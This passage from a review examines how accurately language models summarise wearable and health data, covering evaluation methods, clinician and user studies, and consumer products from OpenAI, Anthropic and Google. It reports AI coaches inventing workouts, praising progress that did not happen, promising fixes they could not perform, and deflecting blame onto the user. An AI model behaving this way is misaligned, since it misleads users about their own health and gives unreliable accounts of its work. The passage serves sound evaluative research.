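Without the statistics and other background information, only 5 of the model's 50 new descriptions were accurate, compared with 49 of 50 when it had the information. This is strong evidence that precomputed statistics prevent false claims, although the missing background may also have contributed to the errors.

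These results are compatible with the dementia study, where models given precomputed statistics reported at most 36.7% of the abnormalities. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the claims in the text were true, while Shukla and colleagues checked whether the text included the events in the data. A summary can therefore pass the first check and still leave out most of what a doctor needs.

People who mark errors, like code that recomputes claims, check only what a summary says, so they will miss omissions unless they also have a list of facts to look for. They also work slowly, so they are most useful for checking an automatic method on a sample. For example, if annotators and code label the same 200 claims, the disagreements will show whether the code misidentifies periods, overlooks certain wordings or applies too wide a tolerance.

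No method can show on its own that a model used the person's readings, because a plausible general statement may happen to be true. Withholding the data, as Lee and colleagues did with their questions, can help reveal such cases.

The table shows which errors each method can detect. Recomputing the claims and measuring event recall can together detect all three kinds, as long as the checker extracts the claims correctly and chooses a sensible list of events.

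| Method | Misstatement | Omission | Fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim recomputation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Event recall | Only if an abnormal value is called normal or not mentioned | Yes, for events on the list | No |
| Coverage | No | Only if a whole measure is missing | No |
| Text overlap (BLEU, ROUGE-L) | Barely | Partly, if the reference includes the fact | Barely |
| Consistency score (SummaC, AlignScore) | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
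| Overall grade from a model | Unreliably | Unreliably | Unreliably |
| Yes/no rubrics | If a rubric covers it | If a rubric covers it | If a rubric covers it |
| Overall grade from an expert | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Error marking by people with the data | Yes | Only with a list of facts | Yes |

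## Audits and reader studies with clinicians and users

Scoring a summary's text doesn't show whether a clinician will notice or act on a wrong figure. Four studies gave summaries to clinicians or to people who track their own activity, and two of the studies also checked the numbers. All four relied mainly on versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but people may read their summaries in much the same way.

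### How often the figures were wrong

After their sessions with the 16 cardiac professionals, Pakianathan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 35 new summaries. These covered seven synthetic patients over periods of one week, two weeks, one month, six months and one year. The researchers compared the 184 averages in the summaries with the true values.

Audits can report the errors in a summary as a mean absolute percentage difference (MAPD). This is the average gap between the stated values and the true ones, regardless of direction, with each gap expressed as a percentage of the true value. If a summary correctly gives a blood pressure average of 133 but reports 20 minutes of daily activity as 22, the differences are 0% and 10%, so the MAPD is 5%.

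| Measure | Median difference | MAPD | Averages checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate minutes | 1.98% | 10.72% | 31 |
| Vigorous minutes | 2.54% | 10.46% | 26 |
| Sedentary time | 0.00% | 1.72% | 35 |
| Sleep quality | 3.33% | 1.58% | 13 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.24% | 0.76% | 24 |
| Sleep duration | 0.31% | 0.52% | 31 |
| Diastolic pressure | 0.21% | 0.41% | 24 |
| All | 0.47% | 3.96% | 184 |

(The median for sleep quality must be a mistake. If it were right, at least seven of the 13 differences would be 3.33% or more, and the mean could not be below 1.79%.)

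Most of the averages were close to the truth, but the errors in active minutes were very uneven. At least half of the 31 averages for moderate minutes were within 2% of the true value, yet the mean error was 10.72%, so the 15 largest errors must have averaged at least 20%. By the same reasoning, the 13 largest errors for vigorous minutes averaged at least 18%. A reader who checked two or three figures and found them accurate could easily have trusted another that was badly wrong.

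Some of the large percentage errors may be harmless. If a patient averages 2.4 vigorous minutes a day and the model rounds this to 2, the error is 17% but less than half a minute. The published breakdown doesn't separate such cases from serious errors.

The researchers also checked 25 ranges in ten of the summaries, such as the lowest and highest blood pressure, and all were correct. In the second part of each session, the professionals questioned a chatbot about one patient's data. The chats contained 33 averages, with an MAPD of 2.68% and a median difference of 1.57%, and the researchers found no errors in trends or extremes. These results are good, but they show little about how the chatbot would handle a more difficult record, because all the professionals asked about the same patient.

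In *From Classification to Clinical Insights*, Englhardt, Ma and colleagues (2023) set a harder test with real data. They used 28-day records from people whose questionnaire answers suggested moderate to severe depression or anxiety. Each record had 16 daily measures from a phone and a wearable device, including sleep, physical activity, calls and location. The prompt contained all 448 values as a table, and the model had to point out trends without running code.

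Fifteen people, who didn't need any knowledge of mental health, graded the results. Each received one record as a table and a set of plots, and 32 written accounts of it, eight from each of four models. For each account, they answered yes or no to whether it included numbers, whether every number matched the data, whether it identified specific trends, and whether those trends matched the data.

About 25% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one numerical error, but the share of individual figures that were wrong was probably much lower. If each summary contained six figures, and each figure had the same independent chance of being right, that chance would be about 95%. The risk of an error grows with the number of figures, so at the same accuracy only 56% of summaries with 12 figures would be free of errors.

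The 25% also depends on the graders' accuracy. Fifteen people graded 32 accounts each, which adds up to the study's total of 480, so no account had a second grade to compare with the first. A grader can quickly look up the number of steps on one day, but checking an average means adding up 28 values. Some graders may have judged averages by eye and missed small errors. The graders also judged trends against plots, without a statistical test, so a rise that was only noise could have passed as a trend.

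GPT-4 was more accurate than Google's PaLM 2, which often identified trends but was less likely to get all of them right. PaLM 2 was slightly better at the study's other task, deciding from the same kind of record whether someone was likely to be depressed. Its best score was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore reach the right conclusion more often than another while describing the data less accurately. On the same task, GPT-3.5 rarely referred to the person's numbers and instead wrote general statements about mental health, so checking its text for wrong numbers would reveal few errors.

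### How a small error can change a verdict

MAPD measures how far a figure is from the truth, but for a patient near a guideline threshold the direction of the error matters more. If someone does 160 minutes of moderate activity a week and no vigorous activity, a summary that understates this by 10.7% gives 143 minutes, and the person appears to have missed the 150-minute minimum when they met it. Overstating 140 minutes by the same percentage gives 155, so someone who missed the minimum appears to have met it. For someone who does 300 minutes, a 10.7% error in either direction doesn't change whether they appear to meet the minimum.

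Larger errors affect more people. A 20% understatement would put anyone whose true total was between 150 and 187 minutes below the 150-minute threshold.

Even with a low MAPD, errors in blood pressure can matter clinically, because most people's averages lie within a fairly narrow range. Raising a systolic average from 133 to 140 is an error of 5%, half the MAPD for moderate minutes, but it moves the patient from stage 1 to stage 2 hypertension under American guidelines. Even the audit's typical error of 0.76% could raise a true home average of 134 to 135, which is high under European guidelines.

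The audit did not count wrong threshold verdicts, although one participant noticed a summary that wrongly assigned a stage of hypertension to a patient who was "not actually even within the cut-off points". The blood pressure averages in the audit were very accurate, so the model may have calculated the right average and then misclassified it, or it may have classified a single high reading. The audit can't show which happened because it covered newly written summaries, not the ones the professionals had read, and the model's settings allowed its wording and figures to vary from one run to the next.

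The audit also did not count missed anomalies. A summary of the blood pressure week described earlier would have an MAPD of zero if it gave the average as 133, even if it left out Friday's reading of 152. The researchers did not measure event recall, which would have captured the omission.

The 35 summaries contained only 24 averages of systolic blood pressure, so at least 11 summaries didn't give one, even though the dashboard was for patients at risk of heart disease. Some of the 11 may have given a range instead. There were enough averages of sedentary time for every summary to have one. The 200-character limit probably forced the model to leave some measures out, and it seems to have included sedentary time more often than blood pressure.

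The data may also have made averages easier to get right. ChatGPT wrote programs that generated a year of random values for each patient, based on age, condition and habits. Pakianathan and colleagues acknowledge that such data can't fully reproduce the noise and gaps in real records. If the values varied around a steady level, the average for the first month would be close to the average for the year, and a model could do well by estimating from a few rows. Records in which an illness or a new watch shifted the values partway through the year would be a harder test.

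### What readers liked

People often like reading about their data, as three of the studies measured or recorded in some detail, but these positive responses do not depend on the text being correct.

In *Narrating Fitness*, Strömel, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked 273 activity-tracker users to share their step counts for the past week. Each person then saw the data as a bar chart, a paragraph written by GPT-4, or both. Those who saw only the paragraph reported feeling more absorbed than those who saw only the chart (2.38 against 2.01 out of 5) and finding the experience more rewarding (3.64 against 3.26). They also scored higher on the comparison scale of a reflection questionnaire.

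The groups did not differ significantly in overall reflection or overall engagement. People who saw the paragraph and the chart together did not differ significantly from either other group. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that adding a narrative to a chart makes people reflect more, although *GLOSS* describes the result that way.

The paragraphs also differed from most health summaries because the prompt banned numbers. In interviews before the experiment, ten people discussed some early examples, and several disliked the tone. One compared it to someone speaking to a child or a dog. Strömel and colleagues also worried that negative comments could lead people to brood on their failures. They therefore asked GPT-4 for a neutral overview that was not about performance, and told it to ignore any day with fewer than 1,000 steps.

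These instructions make errors harder to find. A published example describes a "significant increase" in steps at the weekend but gives no figure or rule for what counts as significant, so no calculation can show that the claim is wrong. The example also suggests that a slight fall on Wednesday might be due to fatigue, which step counts alone can't reveal. Ignoring very low days is sensible if the person left the tracker at home, but if they spent the day in bed with a fever, the summary would leave out the most important day of the week.

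Strömel and colleagues describe their text about step counts as "potentially incorrect, but never negative". They reviewed all the paragraphs for potentially harmful content but do not report checking whether the descriptions matched the counts.

Some readers thought GPT-4's text drew on information it didn't have. One was amazed that it "knew exactly how something could have caused me not to hit my targets". The prompt didn't mention targets, and the only activity data were step counts. The reader had probably connected a vague suggestion with something that happened that week, which made the summary seem much better informed than it was.

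Other readers noticed omissions. One, who had seen both the chart and the paragraph, objected that a Thursday with few steps had included more than 90 minutes of rowing. In the interviews, one person complained that an example was so general "you can say that about any week", and wanted to know how many of the seven days had been active. Another wondered whether the text was hiding bad news. These readers easily recognized vagueness and flattery, but they could do so without finding a false statement.

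In a four-week study, summaries that readers liked made no measurable difference to their behaviour. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested an exercise app with 54 Apple Watch owners. Twenty-six had a version with a coach based on GPT-4o, which talked to them, helped plan their week and wrote short comments beside charts of their data. The other 28 had a similar app without a language model. The prompt for the comments contained instructions to describe trends, relate them to the person's goals and celebrate progress.

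Few participants mentioned the comments in interviews, but some of those who did were very enthusiastic. One said, "I need someone to crunch that data", and admitted to being a little obsessed with the results. Ratings of how much insight the app gave into personal data rose by 0.1 points out of 5 with the coach and fell by 0.3 without it.

Both groups became more active. On average, participants took 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, and the share who reached 150 minutes of activity a week doubled from 36% to 72%. The groups did not differ significantly, though the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. Participants' satisfaction with their own activity rose by 1.4 points out of 5 in the group with the coach and by 1.0 in the other group. Jörke and colleagues did not test the survey results for significance, so this difference could be due to chance.

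If the difference in satisfaction is real, one possible reason is that the coach encouraged people to value gardening and other everyday activity, which may have corrected an unfairly low opinion of themselves. Satisfaction could also have risen if the coach celebrated progress that hadn't happened. The researchers measured activity, attitudes and use of the app, but did not check whether the figures in the comments matched the watch data.

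The coach did make errors when using its tools. When it requested health data, code on the phone returned totals and other aggregates, so the model had little arithmetic to do. However, it sometimes called its tools with wrong or invented details, particularly when scheduling or tracking activities. After a failed change to a plan, it might promise to fix the problem later, though it had no way to do so. It also rarely looked up health data unless asked. A coach can write a confident, encouraging message without checking the record, and the reader may assume that it has checked.

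Usability ratings, out of 100, fell over the study by 11.6 points among people with the coach and by 4.7 points among the others. Jörke and colleagues suggest that the coach's mistakes and misunderstandings about what it could do may have contributed. People seem to notice when a workout disappears from a plan, but they would find it much harder to notice that a comment gave last week's average as this week's.

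### Trust and over-reliance

Pakianathan and colleagues asked readers how far they trusted the text as well as what they liked. Each of the 16 professionals reviewed six patients, three with summaries and three without, and adjusted a draft exercise plan for each, taking about five to seven minutes per patient. They then rated their confidence in the finished plan and, if they had seen a summary, their trust in its accuracy, reliability and clinical suitability.

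Trust in the summaries averaged 4.27 out of 5. Confidence in the plan was almost the same with summaries (4.38) as without them (4.27). But trust and confidence were correlated (0.46), which the researchers take to suggest that people relied on the summaries more when they trusted them more.

That is possible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The reported *p* of 0.001 is about what 48 independent ratings would give, but these ratings came from only 16 people. Someone who tends to give high marks would have rated both trust and confidence highly, producing a correlation even if the summaries had no effect on the plan. An easy case could also have raised both ratings. The study didn't measure how much each plan depended on the summary or whether the plan was good.

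The study found no significant difference in workload, but its sessions had no strict time limit, so the effect of time pressure also remains open. In a 20-minute appointment, a summary might save more time than it did in the study, though the clinician would also have less time to check it against the charts.

Several professionals worried about relying too much on the chatbot. One said they might skip the raw data if they had the chatbot, and thought AI could make sports scientists lazier. Another warned against trusting a chatbot's recommendations "a hundred percent". The mental health clinicians in Englhardt and colleagues' study had similar worries. Eight of them looked at 16 charts of one person's data from a single month, then watched GPT-4 write an account of that month and asked it questions. One clinician could imagine reading only the account just before seeing a client, and taking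 it as the answer instead of "pouring over the data yourself".

These clinicians liked GPT-4 pointing to particular dates, such as days with little sleep, because a date could jog a patient's memory. They preferred it to suggest questions for the therapist rather than draw conclusions. Englhardt and colleagues agree that a mistake in a question may do less harm. If a therapist asks, "What happened on the night of the 12th?", the patient can answer that they slept well and had forgotten to wear the watch. A mistaken conclusion such as "Sleep is deteriorating" could go into the notes unchecked. But the model can also leave a problem out of its questions, and the patient may not raise it.

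One of the cardiac professionals trusted AI with means and other descriptive statistics but would "probably not ask" it about correlations. Lee and colleagues' results support this caution, since most of the stronger models did worse on questions that linked two measures. The trust in means is less well founded, because the audit's largest errors were in simple averages of active minutes.

Other participants wanted the summaries to include more links between measures, such as whether blood pressure was worse in weeks with less exercise. These links would make the summaries more useful if they were real, but they would be harder for readers to check from two separate charts.

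The participants were probably better able than most clinicians to spot mistakes. They scored 9.47 out of 12 on a test of reading charts, had an average of nine years' experience, and most already worked with this kind of data. One of them thought the summaries would be more useful to general practitioners, who may find the charts harder to interpret. If so, general practitioners would also be less able to check the summaries for errors.

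### Whether readers notice mistakes

One of the 16 participants reported a wrong blood pressure stage, but this doesn't show how often readers notice errors, because the number of errors in the summaries that the professionals read is unknown. They may have caught the only error, or each may have seen several and the group missed nearly all of them.

To measure how well readers detect errors, researchers need summaries whose errors they already know, usually because they planted them. None of the four studies used such summaries. Their participants said over-reliance was a danger, and clinicians' views are a reasonable guide to where problems might arise, but those views don't show how often a reader would accept a false average or fail to notice that a summary had left out an anomaly.

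The older neonatal intensive care experiments came closer to measuring consequences because they compared the actions staff chose instead of ratings of trust. But they tested different formats (graphs, text by experts, and text by programs such as BT-45, from the BabyTalk project), not accurate and inaccurate versions of the same text. When staff did better with the experts' text, the reason could be that the program's text was badly organized, incomplete or wrong, and the comparison alone can't show whether anyone noticed its faults.

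One participant in Pakianathan and colleagues' study wanted to click on a statement, such as an average of 6.7 hours' sleep, and see the data behind it. Another wanted a notice that AI had generated the text and might be wrong. The researchers recommend both safeguards, along with a display that shows clinicians how often they use the summaries, but they tested none of the three.

Linking the figures in a summary to the data behind them would make some errors much easier to catch. If clicking on "an average of 138" showed the seven blood pressure readings, their total and the division by seven, a clinician would see at once that the average was 133. A link to a chart would help less, because few people can judge an average to within five points by looking at seven dots. In the study, charts were already on the same screen as the summaries, and many participants used them to confirm what they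 had read. Checking against a chart is a good way to find a false peak or a wrong date, but not a wrong mean.

Links reveal omissions less directly, because a summary that leaves out Friday's 152 has no statement about it to click on. A clinician who follows the link from the weekly average may notice the high reading, but one who accepts the average without clicking will not. Using fixed rules to mark abnormal readings on the chart would alert the clinician to them even if the model left them out.

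A general warning that appears under every summary gives readers no reason to check one summary more carefully than another, and many people will probably stop reading it after a few weeks. A warning such as "Three of these seven days have no data" is more useful because it identifies a specific problem. Some readers may ignore even this. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, some language models received a warning of this kind and still reported the partial total as the week's total.

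A trial of these safeguards would need to be larger than the studies so far. Suppose readers catch half of the planted errors without links and 70% with them. Researchers would need about 90 summaries with errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and more if each clinician read several. In the study by Pakianathan and colleagues, 16 professionals reviewed a total of 48 patients with summaries.

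## Reports from products in public use

Most evidence of these errors in everyday products comes from journalists and customers describing what an app wrote about their own data. Their accounts illustrate the errors but rarely include the underlying readings or how many of the app's statements were correct.

### Fowler's test of ChatGPT Health and Claude

OpenAI announced a health feature for ChatGPT on 7 January 2026, promising in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) to help with understanding "patterns over time" and interpreting data from wearables. A few days later, Anthropic launched a similar service for its chatbot, Claude. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, tried both that month and described the results in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

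Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of records, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for recommendations and any red flags. ChatGPT praised his sleep and activity but advised him to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, ChatGPT gave him an F.

When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT called it a blunt reading of device data and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D. He then asked again several times, and the grades ranged from F to B. Claude first gave him a C, and when he repeated the question, its grades varied between C and B−.

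Fowler's doctor rejected the F. The doctor said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove ChatGPT wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless". To look more closely at Fowler's heart health, his doctor ordered a blood test that neither chatbot had suggested. It included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease.

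OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the large swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently in each conversation, and that the company was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbots' answers naturally vary and that Claude could give only general context for health data. Both companies said their products don't replace doctors or provide diagnoses.

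### Wrong numbers and wrong judgements

Fowler doesn't report checking any average against his data, so his test doesn't show whether either chatbot made arithmetic mistakes. The clearest numerical problem was with a trend. When he asked ChatGPT to chart his heart rate over the decade, he saw big jumps whenever he got a new Apple Watch. The "notable increase" may therefore have come from a new watch, although he doesn't say whether the two coincided.

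Looking at each watch's readings separately would help show whether the new watch caused the rise, because a rise caused by the switch would not appear within either watch's readings. A careful summary would include the change of watch before any recommendation to see a doctor.

The grades were wrong mainly because ChatGPT gave some measurements more medical importance than they deserved. It relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Measuring this properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and a watch can only estimate it. Apple says it has validated its estimates, but Fowler reports that independent researchers found they can be too low by an average of 13%. With an error of that size, someone whose true value is 40 would see about 35. A chatbot could average such estimates correctly and still give the person too low a grade.

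Fowler thought Claude made a similar mistake by giving his VO2 max a D+ without enough caution about the estimate. ChatGPT also emphasized heart-rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main basis for an assessment.

No health authority publishes a formula for turning ten years of watch data into a grade from A to F, so there is no reference answer to check a grade against. Repeating the question can still expose a problem. An F and a B can't both be right for the same decade of data, so at least one of those grades was wrong.

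Some of the variation may have come from missing information. Fowler found that ChatGPT repeatedly failed to retain his age, his gender and some recent vital signs, and sometimes left his blood tests out of the analysis. Typical VO2 max falls with age and differs between men and women, so a model missing those details could rate the same reading as poor or good even if its arithmetic were correct.

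Fowler's column does not report how many times he asked each chatbot the question. Claude's narrower range of answers is therefore weak evidence that it was more consistent, because a chatbot asked more times has more chances to give an extreme answer. He was happier with ChatGPT's answers to narrow questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children.

### Complaints about Google's coach

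Google's health coach is a paid assistant that comments on data from Fitbit and Pixel devices. In *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025), Google describes a main agent that handles the conversation and a second agent that fetches and analyses the data, writing code if necessary. This design should prevent many arithmetic errors, but most of the published complaints are about the coach mentioning workouts that never happened.

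The best-known case came from Will Sattelberg, a reviewer who tried the coach shortly before its public release in May 2026. The coach correctly mentioned his sleep and a workout from the day before, but it also mentioned a run he hadn't taken and based the day's advice on it. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) reports that when he challenged this, the coach replied that it had made up the run, but also suggested that he had forgotten to record it. That article gives the distance as five miles, while Sattelberg's full review, 9to5Google's *Fitbit Air is a near-perfect fitness tracker*, gives it as six.

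The review lists the errors he found in two weeks of using the coach. They include all three forms described earlier and some that may have come from elsewhere in the app.

| What went wrong | Form of error | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| A six-mile run that never happened | Fabricated claim | The coach |
| A 15-minute kickboxing session that never happened | Fabricated claim | The coach or the app |
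| A weightlifting workout missing from the coach's account | Omission | The coach's memory or data retrieval |
| Last week's workouts counted in this week's total | Misstatement | Wrong dates |
| A varying heart rate during squats called "steady" | Misstatement | The coach's wording or analysis |
| Praise for a longer workout streak than he had earned | Misstatement | Unclear |
| Mowing the lawn still called a "ride" after he had corrected it | Misstatement | Activity detection, then the coach |

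A small confusion about which dates a weekly total covers can distort a summary. Fitbit's week runs from Sunday to Saturday, but the coach told Sattelberg that Fitbit used a rolling seven-day count. If someone exercises on Thursday, Friday, Saturday and Monday, the rolling count on Tuesday is four workouts, while the count for the Fitbit week is one.

By August, complaints had spread on social media. TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* describes users who found "wildly incorrect" exercise numbers and 5 a.m. runs that never took place. One user's summary analyzed their exercise form, which is a convincing case of fabrication because their Fitbit Inspire can't measure form.

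Other complaints in the article are harder to attribute to the language model. The app recorded folding laundry as swimming and treated hours when a user wasn't wearing the device as sleep. Software that recognizes activities from movement could make both mistakes before a language model received any data. The coach would then be accurately describing a false record, which would look the same to the user as an error by the language model.

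One user got the coach to list all the false statements it had made about their workouts. Such a list is poor evidence by itself, because a model that fabricates workouts can also list false statements it never made or retract true ones. The workout log would be a better check.

A second article, TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’*, reported complaints about food records in September. One user found that the app greatly overestimated the calories in eggs and underestimated those in Greek yogurt, and that its food database contained wrong values. Another complained that it changed workouts and imported data at random. If the database is wrong, the coach can add up a day's meals correctly and still give the wrong total. The article doesn't give the figures, so readers can't judge how large the errors were.

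Sanuj Bhatia gave a more favorable review in *I've used Google Health for 2 months* (2026). He liked the short summaries and found the coach most useful for questions about his own data. When he asked it to compare his sleep on days with and without exercise over the past month, it replied that he slept very slightly better on the days without.

Google's account uses almost the same question as an example. According to Patel and Thng, the coach checks that recent data exist, chooses the measures, compares the relevant days and sets the result against the person's baseline. They don't mention testing whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Suppose someone exercised on 12 days out of 30, and their sleep typically varies by an hour from night to night. A difference in average sleep of less than about 45 minutes between exercise days and other days would not be statistically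 significant at the usual 5% level. Bhatia's "interesting stat" may well have been due to chance.

He also found that the coach treated a single question about taking two supplements as evidence of a nightly habit, and asked about it almost every evening. He could find no way to see or correct the information it had stored. A stored error like this could affect later summaries even if every reading were right.

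### What Google answered and changed

In August, TechRadar sent Google questions about the invented workouts and had received no answer when it published. By early September, an update let users hide the AI completely, which TechRadar took as an apparent admission that the AI had flaws. The option to hide the coach does not make its summaries more accurate for people who still read them.

A larger update followed in October. According to *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026), it addressed problems with the coach's memory, customization, communication and connection to Apple Health, and Google promised further improvements. The memory changes might help the coach forget fewer workouts, but Stinson doesn't mention a specific fix for invented workouts or wrong totals.

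At the end of November, Stinson found that some users were still dissatisfied. Their complaints included long messages that were technically accurate but obvious, outdated or irrelevant. Such complaints could mean that errors had become rarer, but Stinson also cites 9to5Google's first impressions from May, so only part of the article's evidence is about the updated coach.

*I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* (Boxall, 2026) includes a screenshot in which the coach failed to update an entry after someone manually changed the type of workout. This resembles Sattelberg's problem with lawn mowing and suggests that his case was not unique.

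Davies (2026), in *Google Health isn’t showing Fitbit users their daily vitals*, reported a separate fault in November: skin temperature and heart-rate variability readings had disappeared from the app for some users. This was a storage or display failure, not a narration error. But if the readings were also missing from the coach's input, a summary could have left out an unusual night for that reason alone, so users can't always identify the cause of a bad summary.

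### ChatGPT and Apple at the end of 2026

Most people never had access to the version that Fowler tested, because OpenAI replaced it first. On 23 July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a redesigned feature for adults in the United States, on the web and iPhones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from 28 September users could select any health chart or metric to get a personalized explanation, and OpenAI added GPT-6 models to ChatGPT in October.

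Android users had to wait longer. *ChatGPT could soon turn your Android health data into something* (Gangwar, 2026) reported at the start of November that they still couldn't connect data from Google Health. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the Android version on 19 November, and *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) reported its arrival five days later. The Android version works through Health Connect, the Android data store described earlier, and remains limited to the United States.

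The current version can also raise a subject unprompted. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may send an update when it detects a new health trend in connected data. The page doesn't give the rule for identifying a trend, though that rule affects how many of these updates are false alarms. If an app tested ten unchanging measures every week, with new data and a 5% significance level each time, chance alone would produce about 26 false trends a year.

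Apple announced an AI-powered version of its Health app in September. TechRadar's *Apple’s new AI-powered Health app needs to avoid Google's biggest Health mistakes* warns that Apple's customers could have the same trouble as Fitbit users. The warning is based on Google's record, so it isn't evidence that Apple's assistant has misstated anyone's data.

Fowler's grades are therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT would answer now, because both the product and its models have changed. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Kodathala and colleagues' November test, where the frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered at least 96% of questions about synthetic records when given raw numbers. But the researchers tested the models with their own prompts rather than through the consumer products. A product also has to find the right records, retain the user's corrections and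 select what to mention.

### What the makers publish about accuracy

OpenAI says that by January, more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times. The company evaluates health answers with HealthBench, a set of tests for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. In July it reported that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on a harder version of HealthBench, and that physicians had extensively tested the new feature with connected health data.

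The July announcement also warns that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and encourages people to verify important information. Neither of the two announcements nor the help page gives an error rate for averages, trends or alerts. A better HealthBench score could reflect clearer explanations or better advice about when to see a doctor, even if the model misreads a column of heart rates just as often.

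Patel and Thng report even larger numbers for Google's coach, with over a million human annotations and more than 100,000 hours of human evaluation. The evaluators judged safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization, and automatic graders extended their work. Google also stresses the role of its panel of medical experts in the launch. The annotation and hour totals measure how much checking took place, but without the share of answers that failed, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators found one wrong average in a thousand or one in ten.

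Google has published results for research systems, including PH-LLM, which Patel and Thng name as a model for the coach's numerical reasoning. The PH-LLM study found occasional misquoted data but didn't report how often this happened. Even if it had, a research model's results wouldn't describe the finished coach's performance.

Much of the product material gives disclaimers instead of error rates. Boxall quotes the small print for Google's monthly blood pressure report, which limits the feature to "general wellness and informational purposes". This limit has legal consequences. Fowler reports that the head of the US Food and Drug Administration wanted the agency to "get out of the way" of AI innovation but opposed medical claims made without its review, and both OpenAI and Anthropic insist that their chatbots only provide information.

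### What complaints can show

A well-documented complaint can establish that an error occurs. For example, if a user shows a summary that mentions a six-mile run and a log without one, the product has fabricated a claim at least once. Complaints also reveal errors that researchers may not have thought to test, such as a coaching product ignoring a user's correction or treating a passing question as a habit.

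Reports from public use can't establish how often errors occur. Suppose a million people each receive one summary a day. If one summary in 10,000 contains an invented workout, 100 people a day receive one with that error. If one in ten does, 100,000 people do. Either rate could produce a few dozen angry posts, since most people who see an error never write about it.

Sattelberg's review comes closer to an error rate because it covers a known period, but he does not say how many statements he read. He lists seven problems in two weeks. If the coach made ten factual claims a day, 5% were wrong, and if it made 50 a day, 1% were. The true rate would be higher if he missed some errors.

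The errors people report are also a biased sample. Anyone can recognize a run they didn't take, but people usually don't notice wrong averages or omissions. The many reports of invented workouts therefore don't show that models invent data more often than they get averages wrong.

Some complaints may be mistaken. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can show different metrics from apps such as Strava or Oura because those apps may not share a score or may calculate it differently. A user who sees two different sleep figures could reasonably assume that ChatGPT made an error when each figure is correct by its own definition.

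News coverage can make one incident look like several. Sattelberg's phantom run appeared in his own articles and in Android Authority's, with a different distance in each outlet, so someone counting headlines might record it as two runs.

### The data that would settle the question

To measure how often errors occur, a maker would need a random sample of all the summaries it sends, including those that nobody complained about. For each summary, evaluators would need the text, the readings available at the time, the dates and definitions the product used, and the model version. They could then recompute every numerical claim and check any workouts mentioned against the log.

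A sample of 1,000 summaries would be enough for a useful estimate of the error rate. If 50 contained an error, the estimate would be 5%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. Measuring rare but dangerous errors would require a larger sample, or a separate one drawn from people with abnormal readings. Counting omissions would also require a list of expected events, prepared before anyone read the summaries.

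A single overall error rate could hide important differences. According to OpenAI's release notes, free and paying users had different GPT-6 models in October, so results would need to be reported separately for each group. They should also distinguish complete records from those with missing days or a change of device, and errors in the stored data from errors the model introduced. If a maker published these rates each time it changed the model, users could see whether an update had reduced invented workouts or only shortened the messages.

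Outside evaluators could examine the health records of consenting participants and release only the counts, the rules for marking errors and some synthetic examples, so the maker wouldn't have to publish anyone's records.

Outsiders could test a product without the maker's help by loading synthetic records with known averages, trends and gaps into a test account and checking the summaries. That would give an error rate for those records and that version of the product. It wouldn't show how often real customers receive a wrong figure, because only the maker knows what those customers' data look like and which summaries they were sent.
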